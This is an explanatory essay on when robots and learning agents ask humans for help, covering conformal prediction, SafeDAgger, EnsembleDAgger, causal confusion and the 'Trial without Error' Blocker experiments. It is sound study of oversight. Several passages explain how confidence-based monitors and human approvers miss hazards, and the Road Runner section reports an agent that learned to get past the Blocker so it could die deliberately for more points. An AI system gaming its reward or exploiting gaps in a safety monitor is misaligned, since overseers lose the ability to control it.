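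The method limits how often the third case can happen. If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the software ranks them all. It therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of being among the 16 smallest, in which case the software keeps the right option. The person can then choose that option if the robot asks, and the robot will choose it if no others are left. So the robot fails in at most 20 percent of new tasks on average, as long as the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the plan.

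KnowNo used 400 examples, with an adjustment to guard against an unlucky sample. With a worse language model, such a robot asks for help more often, but the guarantee still holds. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E, the system still met its target of 85 percent but would have asked for help in 86 percent of the scenarios. With Google's PaLM 2, it asked in 67 percent.

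The PaLM 2 figure comes from tests with a real robot in an office kitchen. When it could ask for help, the robot chose a correct plan in 87 percent of the scenarios and completed the task in 76 percent. The guarantee covers only the plan, not its execution. Without any help, the robot planned correctly in 62 percent and completed the task in 51 percent. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their scores reached a set total, needed help in 81 percent of the scenarios to plan equally well. In a longer task, sorting toy food by a person's preferences, KnowNo achieved 74 percent against a target of 75 percent. It asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and asked nothing in only 8 percent of the trials.

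KnowNo dates from 2023, and its help rates reflect the language models of that time. Better models would probably leave fewer options above the cut-off. But even with better models, the guarantee only covers the average over all tasks. If one task in twenty involves a metal bowl, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a target of 85 percent. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish between a spilled drink and a kitchen fire.

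### What robots use in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems differ mainly in what they measure before they ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that when thresholds control the requests, the results depend on how accurate the underlying estimates are. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use a driving simulator to give an example of poor estimates. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, a robot with a fixed uncertainty threshold violated a safety rule before asking for help. Later, the same kind of robot asked for help on a curve it could already handle.

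Cai and colleagues instead train the robot to predict when its teacher would step in. During one or two early drives, the teacher watches and takes over whenever the robot's action differs too much from what they would do. The software learns to give high scores to actions the teacher would override, and the robot asks the teacher when a score is unusually high. The scores fall as the robot learns to drive more like the teacher.

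When each method could use 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention, this robot reached its destination in 82 percent of the test drives. EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several copies of a policy disagree, succeeded in 60 percent, and a robot that only copied recorded driving succeeded in 33 percent. The teacher controlled this robot for 24 percent of its training steps, compared with 55 percent for EnsembleDAgger. No human took part in the tests. The teacher was a neural network that succeeded in 84 percent of its own drives. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the teacher behaves correctly.

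Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a written list of options. Errors can build up as the gripper drifts from its target. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) looked for warning signs in the probabilities that such a model calculates while it produces a movement. They recorded a robot arm in a toy kitchen, labelled each step by whether the movement helped with the task, and trained a small classifier to recognise the steps where the robot needed help.

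On familiar tasks, the classifier flagged 78 percent of the steps that needed help, and 80 percent of its flags were correct. Karli and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, with a threshold meant to miss at most 20 percent of those steps. This method flagged 82 percent of them, but only about a third of its flags were correct, because the threshold doesn't limit needless requests. The 20 percent limit was also no longer guaranteed when the researchers moved the objects or brought in new ones, because the new scenes didn't come from the same source as the examples.

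Labelling every step takes an expert a long time, so the team also trained a classifier using only labels for whether each whole attempt had succeeded. It rarely interrupted a successful attempt, but it flagged only about 19 percent of the steps that needed help. An operator who saw only how few interruptions it caused might think it was the better system.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish two reasons for a robot to ask for help. It may not know what the person wants, or it may know but be unable to do it. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of those outcomes with the instruction. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 80 examples, then determines which outcomes to keep. If several remain, the robot asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains,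 it asks the person to take over the arm and show it what to do.

An uncalibrated model was often overconfident when instructions were ambiguous. For example, the robot was told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If every movement the robot generated went to the right-hand hole, the model tended to accept that choice and ignore the possibility that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by having the model first list what the user might mean.

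When the robot asked for help if it was unsure, people had to intervene in 6 percent of the steps in a cup-moving task, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 percent with EnsembleDAgger. In the harder task of inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent. Yuan and colleagues counted each question in words as one step, however long the person took to think about it, so the real saving in attention may be smaller.

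A robot in trouble gains nothing from asking for help if the person can't provide it, so in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used simulated missions to train a policy that asks when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help is likely to make a difference. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it gave to objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules (such as asking when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds) and one with the learned policy.

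| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot asked less often and each request helped more. Workload was highest when the robot never asked, probably because people then had to keep watching it. Participants didn't find the learned policy's alerts significantly more useful or trust the robot significantly more, so they may not have noticed how much better the timing was.

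Of these systems, Jiang and colleagues' comes closest to estimating the value of a request, because it accounts for what the person can contribute as well as the robot's uncertainty. But it measures that contribution in square metres explored, whereas a catch rate would need to measure harm avoided. By the area measure, a robot covering ground quickly towards a steep drop would appear to need no help.

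Ranking these robots by their request rates would be misleading because each team defined and counted requests differently. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that such results are highly sensitive to calibration and the choice of threshold, and recommends reporting both.

### When the robot is confident and wrong

In the highway experiment, a robot with one fixed threshold stopped asking too soon. It eventually became confident everywhere, but it still hit other cars, typically when it merged too close to them. Chernova and Veloso explain that confident mistakes usually come from overgeneralisation, where the classifier extends what it has learned to situations that look similar but need a different action.

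A better threshold can reduce such mistakes, but it can't reveal a danger that the robot's confidence score doesn't measure. In Chernova and Veloso's method, high confidence means the situation resembles earlier demonstrations and those demonstrations agree. In Cai and colleagues' method, a low score means the teacher would probably do the same as the robot. KnowNo compares its scores with answers that a person marked as right, as does Yuan and colleagues' robot. Even the step-by-step labels in *INSIGHT* record whether a movement helps with the task, so carrying the wrong bowl smoothly to the microwave could count as progress.

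All of these measures depend on a person's judgement, which can be wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study of eight people in which the human's correction was better than the robot's own action in only 52 to 70 percent of cases. If a teacher consistently makes the same mistake, a robot that learns from it will become more confident and ask less often.

Corrections removed the last collisions on the simulated highway, but they depend on a teacher who is watching and recognises the mistake. They also come after the robot has acted. In the third kitchen, the teacher could explain the problem with metal bowls only once the bowl was in the microwave. The stricter rule of asking before every use of the microwave could have prevented this, but a person can carefully examine only a limited number of requests.

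## A demonstrated action that the teacher wrongly judged safe

Suppose a teacher steers a kitchen robot 200 times as it carries a pan of hot oil from the stove to a table, past a counter where people stand. Someone turning round there can swing an elbow out by about 30 centimetres, so the pan should stay further away than that, and in 190 of the demonstrations it does. In the other ten, a stool is in the usual path, and the teacher steers the pan around it, within 10 centimetres of the person at the counter. Nobody turns round, so nobody gets burned. The teacher believes all 200 demonstrations are safe and labels them that way.

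The robot's software receives only the sensor readings, the teacher's movements and the label "safe". This is close to the usual arrangement in imitation learning. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the recorded sequences as the only information a learner can use, and says the approach assumes a proficient teacher. Training then looks for the policy whose actions differ least from the teacher's, so a policy that kept its distance from the person when the stool was there would score worse than one that copied the mistake.

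### Why the recordings can't reveal the mistake

Passing 10 centimetres from the people at the counter is safe if they always hear the robot coming and stand still, as they do in a quiet kitchen. In a busy kitchen they sometimes turn round without looking, so the teacher's ten close passes avoided a collision only by luck.

| | Quiet kitchen | Busy kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Wide passes, labelled safe | 190 | 190 |
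| Close passes, labelled safe | 10 | 10 |
| Burns | 0 | 0 |
| Close passes that were dangerous | 0 | 10 |

Only the last row differs, and the software never receives it. Since its input is the same for both kitchens, it will classify the close passes the same way in both. If it flags them, that could be sensible caution, but it would be wrong about the quiet kitchen. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the difference isn't in the recordings.

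Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

P(quiet | data) / P(busy | data) = [P(data | quiet) / P(data | busy)] × [P(quiet) / P(busy)]

If both kitchens are equally likely to produce these recordings, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the recordings don't change the odds. But suppose someone in the busy kitchen turns round during 2 percent of close passes. Ten passes in a row will then go well 82 percent of the time there, and always in the quiet kitchen. The fraction becomes 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2, so a learner that took into account the teacher's luck in burning no one would wrongly become a little more confident that close passes are safe.

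The argument covers only mistakes the teacher makes consistently. If the teacher had labelled three of the ten close passes unsafe, the software could have found the contradiction and asked about it. A robot built on a large pretrained model may also have learned from other data that hot oil near an elbow is dangerous, but further training on this teacher's demonstrations could weaken that knowledge.

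The software could also detect that the ten close passes are unusual, but that might be because they show the teacher at their most skilful, since steering round a stool is harder than following a clear path. Telling the software that 5 percent of the labels are wrong wouldn't help much, because that would indicate about ten mistakes without identifying them.

### Why the robot doesn't ask

When the robot encounters the stool again, it has ten similar demonstrations that all show the same movement. If it asks for confirmation only when its confidence is below a threshold, it therefore acts without asking. Some methods add a separate safety check, but that check can also miss the danger if it measures safety by agreement with the teacher.

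Two of these methods build on DAgger, a way of training in which the robot does some of the acting while the teacher supplies the action they would have taken. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which hands control to the teacher when the robot is likely to stray too far from what the teacher would do. It treats an action as safe if

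(robot's action − teacher's action)² ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. An additional model learns to predict whether the robot will pass this test, so the teacher doesn't have to answer at every step. The method doesn't require a perfect teacher, but the teacher is "assumed to be a good policy". In their racing simulator, Zhang and Cho compared only the steering angles and ignored the brake. A car that steered like the teacher but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

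*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a test of the robot's uncertainty. It trains several neural networks on the same demonstrations and lets the robot act only if the networks' average action is close to the teacher's, as in SafeDAgger, and the variance of their proposed actions is no higher than a threshold χ. Otherwise the teacher acts.

The table applies this rule to the pan, using invented numbers, with τ = 25 and χ = 10. Each of five networks outputs a proposed distance from the person in centimetres.

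| | Stool in the path | Stool, with a more cautious robot | Unfamiliar trolley in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed distances | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 34, 35, 35, 35, 36 | 18, 27, 33, 40, 47 |
| Average | 10 | 35 | 33 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 101 |
| Teacher's distance | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Squared difference from the teacher | 0 | 625 | 4 |
| Who carries the pan | The robot, at 10 cm | The teacher, at 10 cm | The teacher, at 35 cm |

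The rule works well for the trolley. The networks disagree because they haven't seen one before, so the teacher takes over and keeps a safe distance. At the stool, the networks agree with each other and with the teacher, and the robot passes too close. The rule does worse in the middle column, where the robot would have kept its distance, perhaps because engineers had also trained it in other kitchens. Because the rule treats any departure from the teacher's action as dangerous, the teacher takes over the pan and passes at 10 centimetres.

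Menda and colleagues say their rule assumes that an expert will avoid failures and rarely come near them, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous than familiar ones. In a simulated pendulum task that fits this assumption, the doubt test kept the robot close to situations it had seen. Comparing only the robot's and the expert's actions let the robot act in scattered places where it agreed with the expert by chance, and these were often dangerous.

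They also acknowledge "the conflation of safety and familiarity" as a problem for future work. In some environments, they write, the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. The stool creates such a bottleneck. The teacher has shown the robot ten times how to get through it, so the robot's uncertainty is low at the most dangerous point on the route.

### When the same teacher answers the request

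A stricter rule could make the robot ask before every pass, however confident it is. The teacher would look at the stool, the counter and the planned route, judge that 10 centimetres is enough and say yes. The teacher would have examined the request but applied the wrong standard, so this isn't rubber-stamping in the usual sense. Sending fewer requests or allowing more time wouldn't change the answer.

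The teacher's catch rate for this hazard is zero, even if it is high for others. An employer who plants harmful requests to measure the catch rate might miss this. If the teacher helps decide which planted requests count as harmful, none of them will be close passes, and the teacher could get a perfect score.

In Chernova and Veloso's method, the teacher's answer would also become an eleventh demonstration of the close pass. A model trained to copy the teacher's vetoes would also allow the close pass.

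A teacher's answers can even be worse than their demonstrations. Zhang and Cho point out that people drive poorly without feedback from the car. In DAgger, the robot drives most of the time, so a person who turns the wheel to show what they would do can't feel the effect, and their labels are worse as a result.

Some recent systems still trust the human's corrections almost completely. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a training method for humanoid robots in shops. The software estimates whether each of the robot's actions made success more likely, but treats a person's correction as a good example regardless of the estimate. *ROVE* (2026), also on humanoid robots, criticises several methods for assuming that corrections are optimal, because even skilled operators hesitate or pull back a hand when they take over a humanoid close to failure. The researchers tested HG-DAgger,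 which imitates human corrections directly, on two real tasks. The resulting policy often hesitated too, and did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

### When the teacher was right but the robot is wrong

A robot can also go wrong by copying a teacher who made no mistake, for example because its body is different from the teacher's. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot with an arm learned seven household tasks, each from one video of a person. In one task, the person put a saucepan in the sink. If the robot had held the pan the same way, its arm would have hit the edge of the sink, so it went back and gripped the pan from above. When the robot only repeated people's movements, it completed none of the seven tasks, and 13.4 percent of its actions were unsafe.

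The robot may also sense less than the teacher. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. A learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 85 percent of the trials. With a thermal camera added, it succeeded in all 20 trials. A teacher who smells hot wax and lifts the pan gives a good demonstration, but a robot with only an ordinary camera can't record the reason for the action.

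Finally, the situation may have changed since the demonstration. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, give the example of a robot carrying a jar of liquid. A spill is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. A demonstration that was safe in the factory doesn't show the robot that it should take more care in the home.

In these failures, unlike the teacher's mistake, the teacher judged the original action correctly. They may well refuse the robot's version if they can see how its body, sensors or surroundings differ from their own. But getting the robot to ask for confirmation is difficult, since it may be just as confident as it was at the stool.

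### Causal confusion

Sometimes the robot has all the information it needs but connects the action with the wrong part of it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with a car that learns to drive from camera images. The images show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the software can predict braking in the recordings very well from the light. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on, which means it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If engineers cover the dashboard, the software has to rely on the road and drives well.

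The teacher in this example did nothing wrong. Braking turned on the light, but the software treated the light as the cause of braking. The two always occurred together while the teacher was driving, so the mistake did no harm until the software had to make the decisions.

The dashboard light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also report results from an earlier study by Wang and others, which tested driving software in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The study compared a version of the software that received only the current view with one that also received the car's recent path.

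| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The version with more information predicted recorded driving better but drove worse. It travelled only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision figures varied widely. A likely explanation is that the recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and copying that is usually a good prediction. An engineer who tested both versions only on demonstrations held back from training would have chosen the one that drove worse. The same test would miss the mistake at the stool, because the held-back demonstrations come from the same teacher.

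To fix this, de Haan and colleagues split the robot's input into separate factors, each of which might be a cause of the teacher's actions. With 30 factors, as in the video game Pong, there are more than a billion possible combinations. They trained one network that could act on any combination, then searched for the right one by letting the robot try some out and scoring the results, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different combinations led to different actions. Both methods worked in two simple control tasks. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but asking the expert didn't. The researchers think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of how well the robot does the task. So even a competent person's confirmation of a robot's actions may not show that the robot will do the task well.

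*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that researchers had tested this fix only in simplified environments, where they had added the misleading signal themselves. The paper focuses on robots that repeat their previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of the problem. Such a robot might keep carrying the pan forward because it was already moving, even after someone stepped in its way.

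Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They write that each form has so far needed its own fix or repeated, expensive queries to an expert. In their system, a small module learns from an operator's takeovers how to correct a large robot model. If the module receives the large model's intended action as an input, it can learn to cancel that action and then has to imitate the operator from scratch. Removing the input solved this. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10 to 53 percent.

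However, Guo and colleagues consider the job done when the robot's actions meet the operator's expectations. An operator who was happy with 10 centimetres would never take over at the stool, so the module would have nothing to correct.

### How hard it is to demonstrate safely

The invented teacher got 190 of 200 demonstrations right, but people can do far worse in a difficult task. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) asked 20 people to fly a simulated lunar lander with two joysticks. Each person made 30 attempts alone and 30 with an automated assistant that had no information about the task. The assistant took over when the lander got too close to an obstacle and otherwise blocked inputs that conflicted with keeping the lander safe.

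People produced a safe, successful demonstration in 38.5 percent of attempts without help and 96 percent with it. In the hardest setting, a narrow passage between two obstacles, the ten people who started without help never succeeded. Those who had first practised with the assistant succeeded in 18 percent of their later attempts without it.

Some successes in the study were similar to the lucky passes at the stool. An attempt counted as a success once the lander crossed a line. In the two easier settings, some people crossed it while the lander was unstable and avoided crashing only because the attempt ended there. At the end of successful attempts, the lander's average tilt across the three settings was 40 to 80 degrees without the assistant, compared with 3 to 6 degrees with it. A robot trained on the unaided successes would have had some near-crashes among its good examples.

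The lander is deliberately hard to fly, so these percentages don't apply to someone guiding a robot arm across a kitchen. But they suggest that understanding a task doesn't guarantee that a person can demonstrate it safely through a joystick.

### What could reveal the mistake at the stool

To tell the busy kitchen from the quiet one, engineers need information that would differ between them. More demonstrations from the same teacher don't provide it.

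Engineers can record what happened after each action. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot that learns partly from its own attempts, which engineers label with their outcomes. From these labels, the software learns to recognise failures and estimate how long the task will take. *ROVE* also scores progress towards completing the task and doesn't imitate every correction. Over three rounds of training, its robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread in a toaster.

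Only the method in *ROVE* drops the assumption that people's corrections are good, and the paper lists the method from *π*0.6* among those that typically make this assumption. Both methods judge actions by how well they help complete the task. All ten close passes delivered the pan, so they were successes by this measure. *ROVE* also subtracts a point for almost every step before the task is finished, to encourage speed. If passing close to the person took 80 steps and a safe detour took 100, the close pass would get the better score.

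Waiting for someone to be burned would be a cruel and slow way to learn that the action is unsafe. Ten harmless passes are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a burn rate as high as 26 percent. If someone turns into the pan in 2 percent of close passes, the robot would need to make 149 close passes to have a 95 percent chance of this happening at least once. If it passes close only when a stool is in the way, on one trip in twenty, that would take about 3,000 trips. It would be much quicker to watch the counter for a few days without any hot oil and count how often people turn round.

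An independent distance sensor would show that the pan came within 10 centimetres of the person, but someone still has to decide how close is too close. In the wax experiment, the thermal camera was useful because the researchers had set a limit of 72°C and labelled failures by the measured temperature, not by a teacher's opinion. If the teacher sets the limit for the pan, it might be 8 centimetres, and the demonstrated action would still count as safe.

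A sensor also has to measure the right thing. Kim and colleagues estimated how much information each camera's image contains about whether the wax is too hot, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary camera scored 0.22 and the thermal camera 0.80. A simple classifier using only the ordinary camera was right 87 percent of the time, but that figure is inflated because the wax was rarely too hot. When the researchers gave overheated and safe wax equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using thermal images during training also improved a robot with an ordinary camera, though the robot became more cautious.

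Another person could review the demonstrations. A reviewer who spots a dangerous pass 60 percent of the time, independently of the teacher, would find about six of the ten, and the disagreement would give engineers a reason to measure the distance. But if both people learned to carry pans in the same kitchen, the reviewer might accept all ten. A second opinion adds little when it has the same source as the first, as the Patriot crews found when a second battery reported the same false missile.

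A teacher can provide a second check on the robot's actions by showing it what not to do. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) used data from 24 people who had tried to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The software favoured situations common in the good attempts and avoided those common in the bad ones. It balanced the pole significantly better than the people had. This works for failures that someone has recognised, but the teacher at the stool doesn't know there is anything to avoid.

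Bahety and colleagues let their robot make mistakes in simulation and trained a separate model for each type of failure, such as a collision or a lost grip, to predict how likely an action is to cause it. The real robot then considers several movements close to the one the person demonstrated, scores each by its highest predicted risk, and carries out the one with the lowest score. If every option is too risky, it undoes its last step and tries another way. With these checks, 0.6 percent of the robot's actions were unsafe, and it completed between 40 and 100 percent of its attempts, depending on the task.

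This method doesn't assume that the demonstration was safe, which makes it the most promising of the learned methods here. But the engineers have to list the types of failure in advance, and the simulation has to resemble the real kitchen. Their list covers collisions, excessive force, exceeded joint limits, lost grips and dropped objects. A pan that passes 10 centimetres from someone who stands still causes none of these. Engineers would have to simulate people who turn round, which they would do only if they had already thought of the danger. The robot also can't undo some failures, such as dropping an object.

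**Safe sets built from demonstrations.** Ahmed and colleagues mark out a region in which they expect a robot to perform as well as it can, and steer it back when it is about to leave. They do this by giving each position of the robot a score:

h = visibility × familiarity

Visibility is high when the robot's camera has the goal near the centre of its view. Familiarity depends on the distance D between what the camera would see and the images in the demonstrations:

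familiarity = exp(−D² / 2)

An image at distance 1 scores 0.61, and one at distance 3 scores 0.01. In tests with a real robot that sorted sweets, success rates rose from 50–70 percent to 82–87 percent.

"Safe" here means likely to complete the task. Like SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, the method still assumes that the demonstrations were safe. The robot has seen the route round the stool ten times, so that route could easily fall inside the region. Ahmed and colleagues add some physical limits, including a minimum height above the table, but tune these from the demonstrations too. If engineers set the minimum distance from people in the same way, the ten close passes could lower it to 10 centimetres.

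The simplest remedy may be a fixed rule that the pan must stay more than 30 centimetres from people, written by someone who has watched them turn round at the counter. The assistant in the lander study similarly used a distance from obstacles that the researchers had chosen. Such a rule needs a sensor that can find people reliably, and its author can get it wrong. It would also stop the robot whenever the stool was in the way, but the robot could then ask someone to move the stool, a request the teacher can answer well without knowing what distance is safe.

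## A human who blocks a learning agent's catastrophic actions

The teacher at the stool couldn't prevent a burn because they didn't recognise the danger. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied a more favourable case in *Trial without Error*, the clearest early test of confirmation during training. A person who knew exactly what a catastrophe looked like checked every action of a learning agent. The agent played Atari video games, so its mistakes hurt nobody.

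The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error instead of demonstrations. The agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned more. Engineers can discourage an action with a penalty, or negative reward, but the agent receives the penalty only after doing the damage. Saunders explains in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that a car that learned this way would have to run people over many times before it learned to avoid them.

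The car could also forget what it learned. Once it avoids people, its new experiences no longer include hitting anyone, and further training on those experiences can overwrite the earlier training, so that the car hits someone again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### How the Blocker takes over from the person

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the person watching considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly is only a poor action, and the person lets it through because the agent has to make some mistakes to learn. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. The scheme works as follows:

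1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person looks at the situation and lets the action through if it is acceptable.
3. If it is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty for its proposal.
4. The software records the situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
5. After a few hours, the researchers use these records to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict what the person would block. The Blocker then replaces the person for the rest of the training.

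The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold low so that the Blocker would miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting that it would also block some harmless actions.

This is closer to a veto than to consent, but the researchers slowed the games down so the person had time to look at every frame.

### Results in three games

Two of the researchers took turns as the overseer. The games had no real catastrophes, so the team chose one for each.

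| | Pong | Space Invaders | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent loses a life on Level 1 |
| Human work | About 4 hours | About 4 hours | About 4.5 hours |
| Catastrophes without oversight | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) |
| Catastrophes with the scheme | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 per frame |
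| Effect on score | The agent still mastered the game | No harm from blocking | Better than with penalties alone |

A Blocker that is too cautious can lower an agent's score. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk on the same project, Evans describes an early version in which the Pong agent scored slightly lower for this reason. In the final experiments, agents with a Blocker generally learned faster and scored better than agents that only received penalties. Part of that gap probably comes from counting the penalties in the score.

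In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent never caused a catastrophe, including during the hours when a person was watching. This is good evidence that confirmation can prevent harm when the approver pays attention to every action and knows what to refuse. The approvers had almost everything the Patriot crews lacked. They had chosen the catastrophe themselves, could see it coming on the screen, and had time to look. They also had a safe alternative ready, which was to move up in Pong and to make the same move without firing in Space Invaders.

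They also didn't need to play well. Saunders points out in the interview that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than finding the best one.

However, the team chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking just before the crash is too late. He suggests blocking the agent well before its actions become dangerous, which also leaves room for human error. With the pan of hot oil, an approver could refuse any route within a metre of the counter instead of judging each pass as it happens.

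### Why penalties alone didn't work

For comparison, the researchers let some agents continue without a Blocker after the human had finished. These agents still received penalties, which in Pong and Road Runner were larger than anything they could gain in a game. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight but never stopped causing them.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game, with the Blocker there to stop it. It made 0.012 attempts per game. When they removed the randomness from its choice of actions, the rate rose to 0.079. When they kept the randomness but stopped the agent from learning any further, the rate was 0.003, and with neither learning nor randomness it was zero. Continued learning was therefore the main cause. The trained agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic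 action varied between one in a billion and 30 percent.

A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory could forget in the same way, so a long period of good behaviour is a weak reason to remove the human check.

### How the agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the scheme cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At this rate, the agent would still die about 100 times in a million frames.

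In the game, the player earns points while running from a coyote. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. An early Blocker stopped the agent from dying in the usual way. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others, and the Blocker did not stop the agent. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

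The agent did this without understanding the Blocker. It tried moves at random, and whenever a fatal one got through and earned points, training made that move more likely. The agent can therefore learn to exploit a rare gap in the Blocker regularly, so the Blocker's catch rate on the person's early records may far overstate how well it will work later.

Pong was easier because a paddle near the bottom of the screen always looks much the same. The researchers even tested the Pong Blocker on an agent they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped every attempt.

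The failure in Road Runner also exposed human mistakes. The researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found wrong labels, although they had been checking every frame and knew what to look for. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They found some of the errors by looking at frames where the Blocker's output differed from the human label. This can catch slips, but not a consistent mistake like the teacher's at the stool.

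### What it costs to check every action

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human work with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time the person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to check for each catastrophic one. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

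0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The cost was this low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, the work would have been

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 111 days

without a break, which is 333 working days of eight hours.

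As the agent improves, the approver has less to hold their attention. With the untrained agent, the person had something to block about every two minutes. With the better one, they would have something to block once in 22 hours, or nearly three working days of approving every action. The researchers' success with the untrained agent is therefore little evidence of how well people would do with the better one. Safety drivers in test cars face a similar change. According to Evans, Google's drivers intervened once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 5,128 miles in 2016.

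Some catastrophes also appear late in training. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

The Blocker saved a lot of work. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) write that a person took 4 hours to check about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders and would have needed 125 hours to check all 5 million. The saving may be larger, since checking 5 million frames at the same rate would take about 500 hours.

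The researchers kept the time to 4 hours by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen. When the person blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent learned to stay at the left edge and rarely went near the other barriers, so collecting examples of those would otherwise have taken an estimated 70 hours. Their other ideas for reducing the work included looking for catastrophes deliberately, calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, and using agents that can predict the results of their actions.

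### An agent that predicts what will happen

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried the last of these ideas in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their agent first learned a model of its environment, a network that predicts the next situation and reward after each action. It used the model to simulate random sequences of actions and took the first step of the best one. Its successful runs gave an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a head start. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over.

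The researchers tested this in two small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. The table shows how often it stepped into either during training.

| | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with a Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with a model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with a model and a Blocker | 7 | 22 |

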